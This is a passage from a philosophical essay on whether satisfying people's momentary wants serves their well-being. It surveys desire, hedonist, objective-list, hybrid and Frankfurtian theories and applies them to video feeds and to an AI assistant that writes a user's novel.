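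Heathwood's account of behavioural desire also raises a difficulty for the adding up. The strength of such a desire depends on what the person would choose over what, and this suggests that we can put a person's desires in order but not say how much stronger one is than another. An order is not enough to get 1,825. (Economists can extract more than an order from choices between gambles, but few people gamble for their next video.)

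However, the distinction does not always support the person's plans. Heathwood describes a smoker who resolves to quit and has intense cravings for a month. He also wants not to smoke, and he acts on that desire all month. In the behavioural sense, he gets what he most wants at every moment, yet he would call it a very hard month. Heathwood agrees that it was, because smoking attracted him and abstaining did not. The benefit of quitting comes later, so if the smoker died of an unrelated aneurysm at the end of the month, he would have been better off smoking.

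The man on the sofa may be in a similar position. The video appeals to him, but he may have resolved to stop at eleven out of duty, without feeling drawn to stopping. On Heathwood's theory, the resolution would then have no weight of its own. The case for stopping would depend on how much he will mind being tired the next day, and it would still be a good one if he will mind that more than he enjoys the video.

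### An urge at midnight and an aim at noon

The strength of a desire can change within hours, so a theory that weighs desires by strength has to specify when to measure it. One answer is to measure it when the person gets the thing or fails to get it. Mariqueo-Russell (2023) calls this view simple concurrentism in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*. Simple concurrentism overvalues fleeting desires. A driver in a rage may want to shout at another motorist more strongly than she has ever wanted to finish the book she is writing. On this view, shouting would do more for her well-being than finishing the book.

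Suppose the man's urge to keep watching has a strength of 8 at midnight and 1 at noon, and his aim of being rested has a steady strength of 3. Another video at midnight satisfies the urge and frustrates the aim, for a net gain of 8 − 3 = 5. The same video at noon would bring a net loss of 2 if it disrupted his rest just as much. A system that used this theory to maximise satisfied wants would therefore offer the video at midnight, when his urge is strongest.

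A defender can reply that a desire may feel stronger or weaker than it is. Someone who forgets to pay off a credit card still wants to pay it, though she feels nothing, and most people strongly want to keep their jobs but rarely notice it. Perhaps the midnight urge feels like an 8 but is really a 2. Mariqueo-Russell accepts the distinction but thinks it only makes the problem rarer, because some fleeting desires really are strong and long-standing ones really do fluctuate.

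He proposes instead to average a desire's strength over the whole time a person has it, and to give extra weight to desires held for longer. Each additional stretch of time adds less weight than the one before, so a weak desire can't outweigh a strong one merely by being old. If the urge to watch is at 8 for two hours a day and at 1 for the other twenty-two, its average is (16 + 22)/24, or about 1.6. The desire to be rested, at 3, now counts for more, and for more still if the viewer has had it for years.

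This result depends on treating each night's urge as a new desire. If it is one desire that has come back every night for ten years, its age counts in its favour too, and it may be as old as the aim. The aim would still have a higher average, but its age would no longer be the reason the theory favours it.

It also matters how many times a satisfied desire counts. Heathwood once suggested handling changes in a desire's strength by dividing the desire into very brief ones, one for each instant. Mariqueo-Russell objects that, if an instant lasts a second, watching a ninety-minute film satisfies 5,400 desires, whereas finishing a book satisfies one. By that count, two hours of autoplaying video would satisfy 7,200. A system that added up satisfied desires this way would nearly always favour watching something over completing a task.

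Mariqueo-Russell's own theory counts desires for more the longer people hold them, which oddly implies that someone who wants to go for a run at some point today should put it off until the evening. He accepts that waiting is better for certain desires, such as the wish to climb Everest before one dies, which may become part of a person's sense of who they are. But where a desire aims at immediate satisfaction, as thirst does, he argues that waiting also frustrates it in the meantime, which cancels the gain. His main reason for giving long-standing desires extra weight is that people tend to identify with them. But if identification is what matters, how long someone has held a desire is only a rough sign of how much they identify with it.

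### What a better-informed self would want

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy challenges the global theory with the case of an orphan who began training as a monk at the earliest age and has led a very sheltered life. He can stay in the monastery, or leave to work as a cook or a gardener. He has no idea what either of those lives would be like, so he chooses to stay. His desire concerns his whole life, and it may be steady and reflect genuine attraction, but his life might still go better outside. A system that served only his existing preferences would keep him in the monastery.

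One response is to count what people would want if they knew more, as informed desire theories do. In a 1979 book, the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a form of utilitarianism that, according to the blogger Gwern in *Against utilitarianism*, measures utility by how far people satisfy the desires of their ideal, fully informed selves. An example from James Griffin, discussed by Heathwood, suggests that this view is not quite right. Griffin might want caviar if he knew all about it, but he has not acquired the taste, so giving it to him now would not benefit him.

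Railton, writing in 1986, acknowledged Brandt's influence but put the question differently. He imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, together with full information about himself and his circumstances, and calls the result A+. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's position. On this view, whatever would satisfy an interest of that kind is good for A. Railton does not ask what A+ wants for himself because the two may need different things. A+ has no use for more knowledge, for example, because he already has all of it.

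Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the imaginary adviser, knows this. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids and how quickly they would help, and he would want Lonnie to drink them. Railton stresses that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and situation make the liquids good for him, and that Lonnie-Plus's approval is only a response to those facts.

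On this version, a system would try to estimate what users would want themselves to choose if they understood their situation. It would suggest water to Lonnie, and perhaps a day in the garden to the monk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a desire theory should count only the satisfaction of desires people actually have. Otherwise it becomes an objective-list theory that uses informed desires as evidence of what belongs on the list. Under this restriction, the water still benefits Lonnie because he wants to feel better, but the day in the garden would benefit the monk only if it satisfied a desire he has or comes to have.

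David Enoch has asked why a desire theorist should idealise our wants at all. We check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, there would be no point in improving the watch. Likewise, if wanting things makes them good for us, there seems to be no reason to improve our wants first. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers that information gives a person a more accurate idea of what she is choosing. People who run ice-cream tastings can make sure that nobody's palate still has toothpaste on it without believing in a correct flavour independent of what the taster likes. This seems right, and it explains why the monk's ignorance matters without assuming that he ought to leave.

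But information doesn't guarantee sensible desires. John Rawls imagined a talented person whose aim in life is to count blades of grass. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, she is a brilliant Harvard mathematician, fully informed about her options, who develops an overriding desire to count the grass on the university's lawns. An informed desire theory implies that this life is best for her. Some people find that impossible to accept, while others accept it, provided she really is informed and has no neurosis.

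Heathwood mentions that a desire theorist can simply accept the conclusion and still criticise some odd or nasty desires on moral or aesthetic grounds. Railton similarly allows that rather unappealing things might be essential to some people's flourishing because of how they are made, and he does not want to rule this out by wishful thinking. Another reply is that no informed person ever does want to spend a life counting grass. Parfit thinks this inadequate, because anyone who agrees that the life would be bad for her if she did want it has already abandoned the theory. If she did want it when informed, a system built to satisfy informed desires would have to keep supplying her with grass to count.

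### Whether anyone could be that well informed

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, had earlier argued that the whole approach is unworkable. As Gwern reconstructs the argument, some information can only be learned through experience, so the informed self would have to live each of the lives it compares. It might live them in turn and remember them all, but then, to apply the point to the monk, someone who remembers being a gardener can't find out what it is like to be a monk who has known nothing else. If it instead forgot each life before starting the next, it would end up with several verdicts, each from inside a different life, and they might contradict one another.

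Gwern replies that the argument works only if the informed self must never make a mistake. We are not perfectly reliable about anything else, and a rough comparison may be enough. One reader of his outline suggested that two lives may be incomparable if equally well-informed versions of a person would disagree about them. Railton had already allowed that several options might tie for best.

Desire theories face a further problem when a person's preferences depend on which life she leads. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone who, if she married, would adopt such high standards that she would find her marriage wanting and prefer to be single. If she stayed single, her standards would be lower and she would rather be married. Parfit offers a partial solution, which is to compare how strongly the person would feel about each choice. In his example, someone would be only mildly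 glad to have gone to a party but very glad to have stayed at home to read *King Lear*, so reading *King Lear* gives him the better evening. This method could also rank the two lives in the marriage example if the woman would be much more dissatisfied in one of them, but not if she would be equally dissatisfied in both.

The philosopher Connie Rosati objects that a person's fully informed self may be like a stranger to her. In a review of Rosati's paper, Norlin (1995) describes someone who makes her friends uncomfortable by freely pointing out their faults. Her informed self, acting as her adviser, would need to empathise with her friends to understand their discomfort fully. She may have no such empathy, so she may not care what the adviser wants for her. Norlin compares this to someone who hates chocolate, who need not order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary self is obsessed with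 it.

Rosati also doubts that the adviser could exist. Suppose the adviser must compare a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of resolute obtuseness. A normal person has to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also notes that her arguments apply only to theories that require full information, so they might not apply to a theory that required only as much as the person herself is capable of knowing.

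Rosati also objects that these accounts identify a person with her current motives, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that ideals can be among a person's motives. But even an adviser who shared all her ideals might not wish her well. Heathwood imagines Griffin's ideal self being so disgusted by his ignorance and poor taste that it wishes him harm. We could stipulate that the adviser wants only what is good for him, but then the theory would explain what is good for him in terms of what is good for him.

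These objections are strong against the idea that an informed self could rank every life a person might lead. They are much weaker in Lonnie's case, which depends on one fact about milk and dehydration. Railton observes that we can often say fairly definitely how someone's desires would change if a few of his beliefs did. The man on the sofa can compare midnight with eleven without living several lives, because he has been tired before and only needs to remember clearly what it was like. But a system that tried to work out which interests a fifteen-year-old should develop would face all the difficulties that Sobel and Rosati raise.

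### What a desire theorist can concede

A desire theorist can therefore accept that people's choices in the moment sometimes go against their long-run interests. On the summative theory, a tired day on which many of the man's other wants go unmet is enough for this to happen. Global and informed theories add further ways it can happen, and Heathwood's distinction explains how a system could perfectly predict what someone watches while supplying little that appeals to him.

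The theories don't support the stronger claim that ranking by predicted choice favours cases where choice and interest diverge. Whether it does depends on what people want at midnight and the next day, and on what the system shows them. No desire theory treats an immediate want as suspect merely because it is immediate, or a plan as authoritative merely because it came first. If the man has a clear idea of what his mornings will be like, doesn't much mind them, and is still glad at noon that he stayed up, a desire theorist has no grounds for saying he should have gone to bed.

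## Pleasure and objective goods: how a want can be satisfied without benefit

A hedonist can question the man's evening on grounds that a desire theorist lacks. Hedonists count a satisfied want as a benefit only if it brings pleasure or prevents pain, so on their view a system could give someone everything he wants and do him no good. Jeremy Bentham's version of hedonism, the simplest, measures the value of a pleasure mainly by its intensity and duration, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, and gives no weight to how much the person wanted it beforehand.

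### Wanting without liking

Research on the brain gives the best evidence that people can want things without enjoying them. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes the experiments that overturned neuroscientists' long-held belief that the chemical dopamine produces pleasure. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, so researchers can measure how much a rat likes a food separately from how hard it tries to get it. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant areas never ate or drank voluntarily, but they reacted normally when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued food more without liking it more.

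In people, suppressing dopamine reduces how much they say they want a reward but not how much they say they like it. Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine, and some drugs for it stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Up to 45 per cent of patients on these drugs may experience strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use. In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a dose of cocaine too small to feel, or another for salt water. They said that both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more often. An economist who looked only at their choices would have concluded that they clearly preferred the cocaine, even though it gave them no pleasure they could detect.

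Robinson and Berridge propose that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people more reactive, so that reminders of the drug trigger stronger and stronger wanting. People can come to want the drug more without liking it less. In a study that followed drinkers for ten years, those who developed alcohol use disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it stayed high. A hedonist can therefore accept that people enjoy what they crave and still object that the craving leads them away from something they would enjoy more. Suppose a woman would get 3 units of pleasure from an evening of videos and 5 from an evening with friends. If the sight of her phone makes her want the videos more than the evening with friends, a system that satisfies the stronger want leaves her with 2 fewer units of pleasure than she could have had.

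The theory was developed to explain drug addiction, though Robinson and Berridge now think that some people develop gambling and other behavioural addictions in a similar way. One finding they connect with gambling might also apply to feeds, where only some of the clips are good. Rats were more attracted to a signal that predicted a reward half the time than to one that predicted it every time. However, none of these experiments tested feeds. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, treats splits between wanting and liking as exceptions, which often involve drugs or other interference with dopamine. On this account, people normally want things because they find them rewarding.

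"Wanting" also has a special meaning here, which *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains as an urge triggered by a cue, distinct from an ordinary desire for a goal the person has in mind. Someone can feel a pull towards her phone without wishing to spend the evening on it. The research shows that such urges can drive behaviour without pleasure, but it does not show how much ordinary scrolling they explain.

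### Mistakes about what one will enjoy

People without any such urge can still be wrong about what they will enjoy. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, appeals to common experience, not experiments. People are often disappointed when they get what they wanted, and some shy people who did not want friendship or love find that their lives are better for it after somebody persuades them to try.

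A system that learns from behaviour can correct some of these mistakes more easily than others. If a woman expects to love a game but is bored within a week, she'll probably stop playing, and the system will have a record of that. If she wrongly expects to hate singing in a choir, she never joins one, so the system has no record of what she missed.

Pleasure can also be hard to get by aiming at it. The usual explanation of this "paradox of hedonism", given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that someone consciously trying to maximise his own pleasure can't immerse himself in a book or a game. A reader who checks every few minutes whether something else would be more fun will probably not enjoy the novel much. But the paradox doesn't stop anyone else from aiming at her pleasure, as a good host does. A hedonist could welcome a system that picked the right novel and then left her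 alone with it. The system would have to predict her enjoyment over a whole evening, which may be quite different from predicting what she will tap next.

### Mill's competent judges

Parfit's example of a very long, dull life raises a problem for Bentham's way of adding up pleasure. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, an oyster that feels a faint pleasure for long enough has a better life, by Bentham's measure, than a person who lives eighty very fulfilling years. Yet many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived.

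In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill tried to avoid this result by arguing that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. He says that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who know both prefer, leaving aside any feeling that they morally ought to. If they wouldn't give it up for any amount of the other, it is higher in quality. When the judges disagree, the majority decides. Mill adds that we can only compare quantities the same way, since only people who have felt two pains can tell us which is worse.

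These judges are real people whom one could ask, unlike the fully informed selves of some desire theories. But Mill does not think their everyday choices reveal their judgment. He says people often choose the nearer good while knowing it is less valuable, as when they indulge themselves in ways that harm their health.

Mill also thinks people can stop being competent judges of pleasures. He compares the capacity for nobler feelings to "a very tender plant", which soon dies in most young people if their work and company give them no chance to exercise it. They then turn to lesser pleasures because they can no longer get, or no longer enjoy, anything else. Someone who used to love long novels and now can't finish a chapter has experienced both novels and short clips, but on Mill's account her preference for clips no longer counts for much. If her feed helped cause the change, it would be odd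 to cite that preference as evidence that the feed is good for her.

This makes Mill's claim hard to refute. Whenever someone who knows both pleasures prefers the lower one, Mill can say that she is weak or has lost her capacity for the higher. He doubts that anyone who remained equally open to both has ever calmly preferred the lower, but he gives no independent test of who is still open to both. A more familiar objection is that he has abandoned hedonism. If reading Shakespeare is better because it is nobler, then nobility seems to be valuable in itself. Mill could reply that nobility makes a pleasure more pleasant, though it isn't obvious how.

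### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) asked what else could matter to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. He imagined scientists who could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. You would choose your experiences in advance, and once inside you would not know you were on a machine. Plugging in for life would be an excellent choice if only experience mattered, but Nozick thought it would be a terrible one because we also want to do things and to be a certain sort of person.

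Nozick then considered better machines. According to a university *Lecture Supplement on Robert Nozick’s “The Experience Machine”*, one would also turn you into whatever sort of person you wanted to be, and another would also bring about the right results in the world. He thought we still wouldn't plug in, because we want to live our lives ourselves, in contact with reality.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that hedonists should admit how strongly people feel about the experience machine and explain why they would feel that way even if hedonism were true. People who believe reading and friendship are valuable apart from pleasure become more absorbed in them and so enjoy them more. Hedonists therefore have a reason to want people to hold these beliefs, even though the beliefs lead people to refuse to plug in. I would need other grounds for these beliefs before treating my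 own refusal as proof that they are true.

That weakens the refusal as evidence against hedonism, since people would refuse either way. But it doesn't show they are wrong to refuse, and a hedonist must still hold that someone who plugs in and enjoys it loses nothing.

### The cook and the doctor

Objective-list theorists think that the person in the tank loses things such as real friends and real achievements. The oldest form of their argument is about food. In Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1925), Socrates expects that if he ever had to defend himself in court, he would be like a doctor tried by a jury of children, with a cook as the prosecutor. The cook would tell the children that the doctor cuts, burns and starves them and makes them drink bitter medicine, whereas the cook used to give them plenty of nice things. The doctor could only answer that he did it all for their health,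 and the children would shout him down.

The children are right about which man they enjoyed more, and a larger jury would confirm it. But their votes measure how pleasant the treatment was, not whether it was good for them. Developers who train an assistant on people's immediate approval of its answers similarly risk measuring how much people like the answers instead of whether they benefit from them.

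But hedonists and desire theorists can side with the doctor too, because illness hurts and sick children want to get better. A pleasure that does no later harm is a harder case for them. In Plato's telling, Socrates finds one while arguing with Callicles, who thinks people should let their desires grow as strong as possible and satisfy every one. If wanting nothing made people happy, Callicles says, stones and corpses would be extremely happy. Socrates compares the life Callicles recommends to filling leaky jars day and night. He then asks about a man who has an itch and can scratch it as much as he likes, all his life. Callicles answers that the man would live pleasantly, and therefore happily.

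The scratcher always has a want, always satisfies it and enjoys doing so. If he feels no boredom and has no wish for a different life, neither a hedonist nor a desire theorist can easily explain what is wrong with his life. An objective-list theorist can explain it by pointing out that the scratcher has learned nothing, made nothing and loved nobody. Parents would want more than this for a child, even if scratching would keep the child perfectly content.

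### What goes on the list, and why

Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, lists achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. Reichlin lists friendship and other close relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy and health.

Perfectionists think such things belong together because they develop human nature. People are social and rational animals, so friendship and knowledge are good for them, and the scratcher's life goes badly because he hardly uses his human capacities. Aristotle similarly argued that reasoning is the characteristic human activity and that our good lies in doing it well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection that being a good example of a human being may not be the same as living the life that is best for you. Reichlin also complains that many perfectionists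 rely on a controversial metaphysics of human nature and hold up one ideal life for everybody.

Fletcher distinguishes which things are good for people from what makes them good. Similarly, the Ten Commandments list wrong actions, whereas the theory that actions are wrong because God forbids them explains what makes them wrong. Objective-list theorists offer a list of goods, and hedonists offer a list with one item, pleasure. Desire theorists offer an explanation instead. They say things are good for us because we want them, so we have to look at each person's desires to find out what those things are. Perfectionists also offer an explanation, and theirs can support a list of goods.

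Under this classification, hedonism depends less on people's attitudes than it seems to. Fletcher imagines an ascetic who avoids pleasure because he fears it will corrupt his soul. If he feels pleasure anyway, a hedonist must say it is good for him, even though he doesn't want it. A platform designed on hedonist principles could therefore disregard what its users want just as much as one designed to promote knowledge.

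### A novel that an assistant writes

Suppose a woman has for years wanted a finished novel. She types a page of plot notes, and an AI assistant writes the book in an afternoon. The book is good, and she knows she didn't write it. Writing it herself would have taken two years of evenings.

On a desire theory, whether she benefits depends on what she wanted. If she wanted the story to exist so that her daughter could read it, she has it two years early and has lost nothing. If she wanted to write a novel, the assistant has not satisfied that desire, and she may never satisfy it if she now drops the project. The request "I want a finished novel" fits either desire. Desire theorists make a similar point about Nozick's tank, where someone who wants to write a great novel gets only the experience of writing one.

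A hedonist would compare how much she would enjoy each option. Suppose writing the book herself would have brought her 70 units of pleasure from being absorbed in the work, 40 of frustration, and 20 of pleasure when she finished, for a net total of 50. The assistant's book brings her 5, and she spends the free evenings on things that bring her 30, so her total is 35 and she is 15 worse off. If writing would instead have brought 40 of absorption and 70 of frustration, its total would have been −10, and the assistant leaves her 45 better off. In both cases, a hedonist wouldn't count her not having written the book as a further loss.

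A theorist who lists achievement among the objective goods does see a loss. Fletcher describes achievement as succeeding in one's aim, and most of the success here isn't the woman's own. She has lost the chance of an achievement, and perhaps of what she would have learned from it, even if she is delighted with the book. She has also gained two years of evenings for friends or another ambitious project. If she had thrown out half the chapters and rewritten the rest, the novel would be more her own, as a film is partly its director's achievement.

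Cosmos Institute's *The Model and the Tree*, an essay on whether happiness can be optimised, distinguishes help that extends a person's deliberation, as a map or a pencil does, from help that replaces it. By that test, an assistant that points out a slow chapter helps a novelist write, while one that supplies the chapter makes her decisions for her. The essay concludes that nobody can optimise another person's flourishing from outside, because flourishing consists in directing one's own life. This seems true of the parts of a good life that people have to do for themselves. Nobody else can write the novelist's book for her, but others can teach her, comment on her drafts and leave her evenings free.

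### Tasioulas on preferences and AI

Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, thinks people who work on AI too readily treat ethics as satisfying preferences. His main example is *Human Compatible* (2019) by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. As Tasioulas reads him, Russell thinks the right action is whatever best fulfils human preferences, which turns ethics into a problem of prediction and optimisation. Tasioulas objects that preferences may rest on prejudice or false information, or may be ways of coping with oppression, so we have to ask what our preferences should be and can't treat the ones we have as the final measure of value.

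He also asks why, on Russell's view, Romans shouldn't feed a few Christians to the lions if enough spectators would enjoy it. This is a good objection to maximising satisfaction by harming other people, but it doesn't show that the spectators get no benefit. His view of well-being is more relevant here. Tasioulas thinks that well-being consists mainly in successfully engaging in valuable pursuits, which nobody can do passively. If it were an end state such as pleasure or satisfied preferences, a government could in principle produce it by putting a happiness drug in the water supply. Because he thinks well-being requires active engagement, he doubts that a basic income would be enough to compensate people who lost their jobs to automation, unless they could find similar fulfilment in art, friendship, play or religion.

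A desire theorist can reply to the drug example that people who want to take part in things don't get what they want by drinking the drug, unless it also changes their desires. Tasioulas also acknowledges that some philosophers have modified preference utilitarianism to deal with prejudice and false information, but he doesn't examine their versions in this essay.

Tasioulas's argument about incommensurable values is harder for a preference-maximiser to accommodate. He says that teaching may suit someone better than surgery even if no single profession is best for her, because the values involved conflict and have no common measure. If he is right, the single best option that a system tries to compute may not exist. The system could still rule out surgery and offer her several careers, none worse than the others. Tasioulas would want her to choose among them herself, since people express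 and develop their characters through such choices.

### Whether a person's good must engage her

An objective list theory may imply that a person's life is going well even though she hates it. Railton called this "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good", and held that what is good for a person must be able to engage her. Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, observes that many philosophers accept this requirement but disagree about how to understand it. It might mean that she has to care about the thing now, or only that she would care about it if she tried it or thought about it clearly.

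Fletcher replies that every good on his list already involves a favourable attitude. Friendship requires affection, and nobody achieves anything without aiming at it. This rules out the crudest lists, such as one that counts a person as flourishing because she fills an assigned social role she loathes. But suppose the woman sends the assistant away and writes the novel herself because a friend has told her that achievement is good for her. She aimed at finishing and succeeded, so she has an achievement, even though both the work and the book bore her. Reichlin makes a related point about friendship. A man may drift into a friendship he never wanted, and wishing his friend well doesn't mean he wanted the friendship.

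Reichlin answers Railton by predicting that most reasonable people will come to value the goods on the list once they have experienced them. He accepts that some won't, and that autonomy, for example, may be worth less to people who find decisions very stressful. This view is sensible for people in general but less helpful to a system serving one person, because her lack of interest in a good may mean either that she hasn't tried it yet or that it doesn't suit her.

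### Who writes the list

Reichlin thinks critics exaggerate how much lists of objective goods differ, and says friendship, knowledge and achievement appear on all of them. But knowledge isn't on Fletcher's list, because Fletcher suspects it benefits people only when they are achieving something or exercising a virtue. Their lists have six items each and share only friendship and achievement. Reichlin leaves out virtue, and doubts that pleasure belongs on a list because it rarely satisfies people for long.

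To test whether something is missing from the list of goods, Fletcher imagines two people who have exactly the same goods, then gives one of them something extra, such as knowledge. If that person now seems better off, that is some evidence that knowledge belongs on the list. Critics call this arbitrary because it relies on intuition. Fletcher replies that every theory stops explaining somewhere, and that hedonists can't say much about why pleasure is good either. This is fair, but it doesn't help two people with different intuitions resolve their disagreement.

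Reichlin offers something closer to a public test. A thing belongs on the list if it meets all five of these conditions:

- most people want it most of the time
- most people who get it enjoy it, including those who hadn't wanted it
- the satisfaction lasts
- people can come to appreciate a benefit that they hadn't noticed
- they miss it badly when they lose it, even if they had barely noticed having it.

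Late-night comedy clips might meet the first two conditions but would probably fail the third. An addictive drug would probably fail it too, even if people missed the drug badly. The conditions base the list on evidence that researchers could collect, but they concern what most people value, so they can't show that an unusual person is mistaken about her own good. Reichlin accepts that collecting stamps can be a worthwhile achievement but denies that counting blades of grass can, on the grounds that a goal must have a recognisable place in human life. Rawls's mathematician, who counts blades of grass, could reasonably ask why a goal must meet that requirement.

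Even people who agree on a list of goods may disagree about their weights. Suppose that writing the novel would give the woman 5 more units of achievement and 8 fewer units of pleasure than using the assistant. She should use the assistant if the two goods count equally, but write the book if achievement counts double, since 10 is more than 8. Fletcher deliberately leaves such questions open, and Reichlin ranks none of the goods above the others. Autonomy can also conflict with other goods. An app that stopped the man's videos at eleven against his will might improve his health, but it would take away some of his control over his evening.

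### Requiring both a good object and engagement

Hybrid theories are designed to keep the list while meeting Railton's requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as holding that certain things are good for people independently of pleasure and desire, but benefit people only when they bring pleasure or satisfy a desire. On a strict version, a novelist who loves writing her book benefits from it, but the bored novelist doesn't, because she doesn't care about her book, and neither does the scratcher, because scratching isn't worthwhile.

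A simple model of this multiplies how worthwhile something is by how much it engages the person. Suppose the man's comedy clips have a worth of 2 and an engagement of 0.9, for a score of 1.8, while a series of lectures has a worth of 8 but an engagement of only 0.1, for a score of 0.8. Replacing the comedy with the lectures would make his evening worse. A funny science programme, with a worth of 5 and an engagement of 0.7, would score 3.5. A hybrid theorist therefore has reason to object both to a feed that supplies whatever holds his attention and to one that supplies worthwhile material he doesn't care about.

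The strict hybrid theory has trouble with simple pleasures. A hot bath feels good but isn't especially worthwhile apart from the pleasure. A hybrid theorist can either say that the bath does the bather no good, which is hard to believe, or add pleasure to the list of objective goods, in which case the scratcher benefits after all. It seems better to count pleasure for something by itself and for more when its object is worthwhile, so that the scratcher's life has some value but not much. Health raises a different problem. Reichlin thinks that it benefits people who never think about it until they fall ill, but a strict hybrid theorist has to treat their unnoticed health as only a means to other goods.

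Hybrid theorists also have to decide whether a good benefits people only if they wanted it beforehand, or also if they come to value it afterward. If they must want it beforehand, a shy man who had no wish for friends gets no benefit from his first friendship until he comes to want it. If it is enough that he values the friendship once he has it, a system could benefit people by offering them things they don't yet want, though their past choices might give little sign of which things those are.

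## The view that wants should answer to reflection

At midnight, the man on the sofa wants another video and wishes he didn't, though he may have no opinion about what well-being is. In a 1971 article, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that having wishes of this kind about one's own desires distinguishes persons from other creatures. Many animals have desires and make choices, but he thought only people care which of their desires they act on.

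### Desires about desires

According to course notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, such as watch another video. A person's will is whichever first-order desire moves them to act. Second-order desires are about which desires to have. Frankfurt cares most about those he calls second-order volitions, which are desires that a particular first-order desire be one's will. A doctor who treats addicts might have a second-order desire to feel a craving for the drug, so that he can understand his patients. But this isn't a second-order volition, because he doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug.

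Frankfurt then compares three addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug and wants not to act on that desire, but he acts on it anyway. Frankfurt thinks this man can truthfully say that the force moving him is not his own. The wanton addict may have conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. Frankfurt calls any creature without second-order volitions a wanton, including young children and all nonhuman animals. The willing addict is delighted to be addicted. Frankfurt says he takes the drug freely but lacks free will, since the craving would move him whether or not he approved of it. The philosopher Scanlon explains that the match between the willing addict's craving and his approval is only a coincidence.

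Three people could watch videos until midnight, one in each of these ways. Their viewing records would look the same, but only the unwilling viewer could complain that he had acted against his own will.

In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) describes the desires we find in ourselves as raw material. We identify with a desire when we accept it as our own and give it some place, even a low one, among our priorities. He imagines a father who adores his son and is horrified to notice a sudden impulse to kill him. Firing a pistol at the boy would satisfy the impulse, but Frankfurt denies that this gives the father even a weak reason to fire. A theory that adds up desires by strength would instead give the impulse some weight and let the father's love outweigh it.

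The distinction between desires and volitions also helps with Parfit's example of someone in great pain who wants the pain to stop but would rather not have that desire. Since he is in agony, he is entirely willing for the desire to move him, so he identifies with it and the desire still counts.

### A check that needs no list of goods

Checking wants against reflection relies only on the person's own attitudes. Suppose one viewer wishes that comedy clips didn't attract him, and another is glad that they do. An app that followed their reflection would stop showing clips to the first viewer and keep showing them to the second, and nobody would have to decide whether comedy is worth two hours. Frankfurt argues that even a correct account of what is valuable wouldn't tell anyone how to live, because we reasonably ignore many valuable things that don't fit into our lives.

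People can still make mistakes by this standard. Vitamins were important to the ancient Greeks, who had never heard of them, because the Greeks cared about health. Sleep may matter to the man on the sofa in the same way, because of something else he cares about. Frankfurt adds that his account could allow for what people would care about if they were properly acquainted with it, which brings the account closer to informed-desire theories.

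However, Frankfurt is explaining freedom of the will, not well-being. He says that someone may fully accept himself and still meet with terrible suffering, disappointment and failure. So if the man wishes that he weren't moved to watch, it follows that his will isn't free, but it doesn't yet follow that his life is going worse. A desire theorist who counts wants about one's life as a whole could argue that it is. A hedonist would want to know whether he is less happy.

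The check may also be too easy to pass. Frankfurt says we accept most of our desires without noticing, and sometimes accept them in weary resignation. A man who resigns himself to being someone who stays up late is no longer an unwilling viewer, so his desire to keep watching could pass the check.

Frankfurt also distinguishes between desires we merely accept and things we care about. Someone who idly flicks away a crumb is willing to be moved by that desire, but wouldn't mind if it vanished. When we care about something, we want to go on wanting it, and we feel it as a lapse if the desire fades. Someone could spend a whole evening watching clips out of desires like the one to flick away the crumb. He would disown none of them, but they could still use up the time for everything he cares about. This probably describes more evenings than the comparison with addicts does.

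Cosmos Institute's *What You Want To Want*, an essay that applies Frankfurt's ideas to phones, also doubts that most users are unwilling addicts. It cites a survey of more than 3,000 students, 74 per cent of whom had tried to cut down on phone use. But most people also say they want to sleep more or drink less, and regret doesn't prove compulsion. According to the essay, most people can regain control without treatment by deleting an app or changing a setting. That is plausible, though the essay gives no figures on how many people delete an app and stay away from it.

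### Sen's rankings of rankings

The man on the sofa wants to stop for his own sake, but people also resist their wants for the sake of others. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, objects that economists use a single preference ranking to describe what a person chooses, measure her welfare and represent her view of what she ought to do. Sen thought that someone with only one such ranking would be "close to being a social moron".

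His argument depends on a distinction between sympathy and commitment. If hearing about torture makes you feel ill, your concern is sympathy, and you would feel better if the torture stopped. If it doesn't make you any worse off but you think it wrong and are ready to do something about it, your concern is commitment. Acting on sympathy can improve your own welfare, while commitment can lead you to choose something you know is worse for you.

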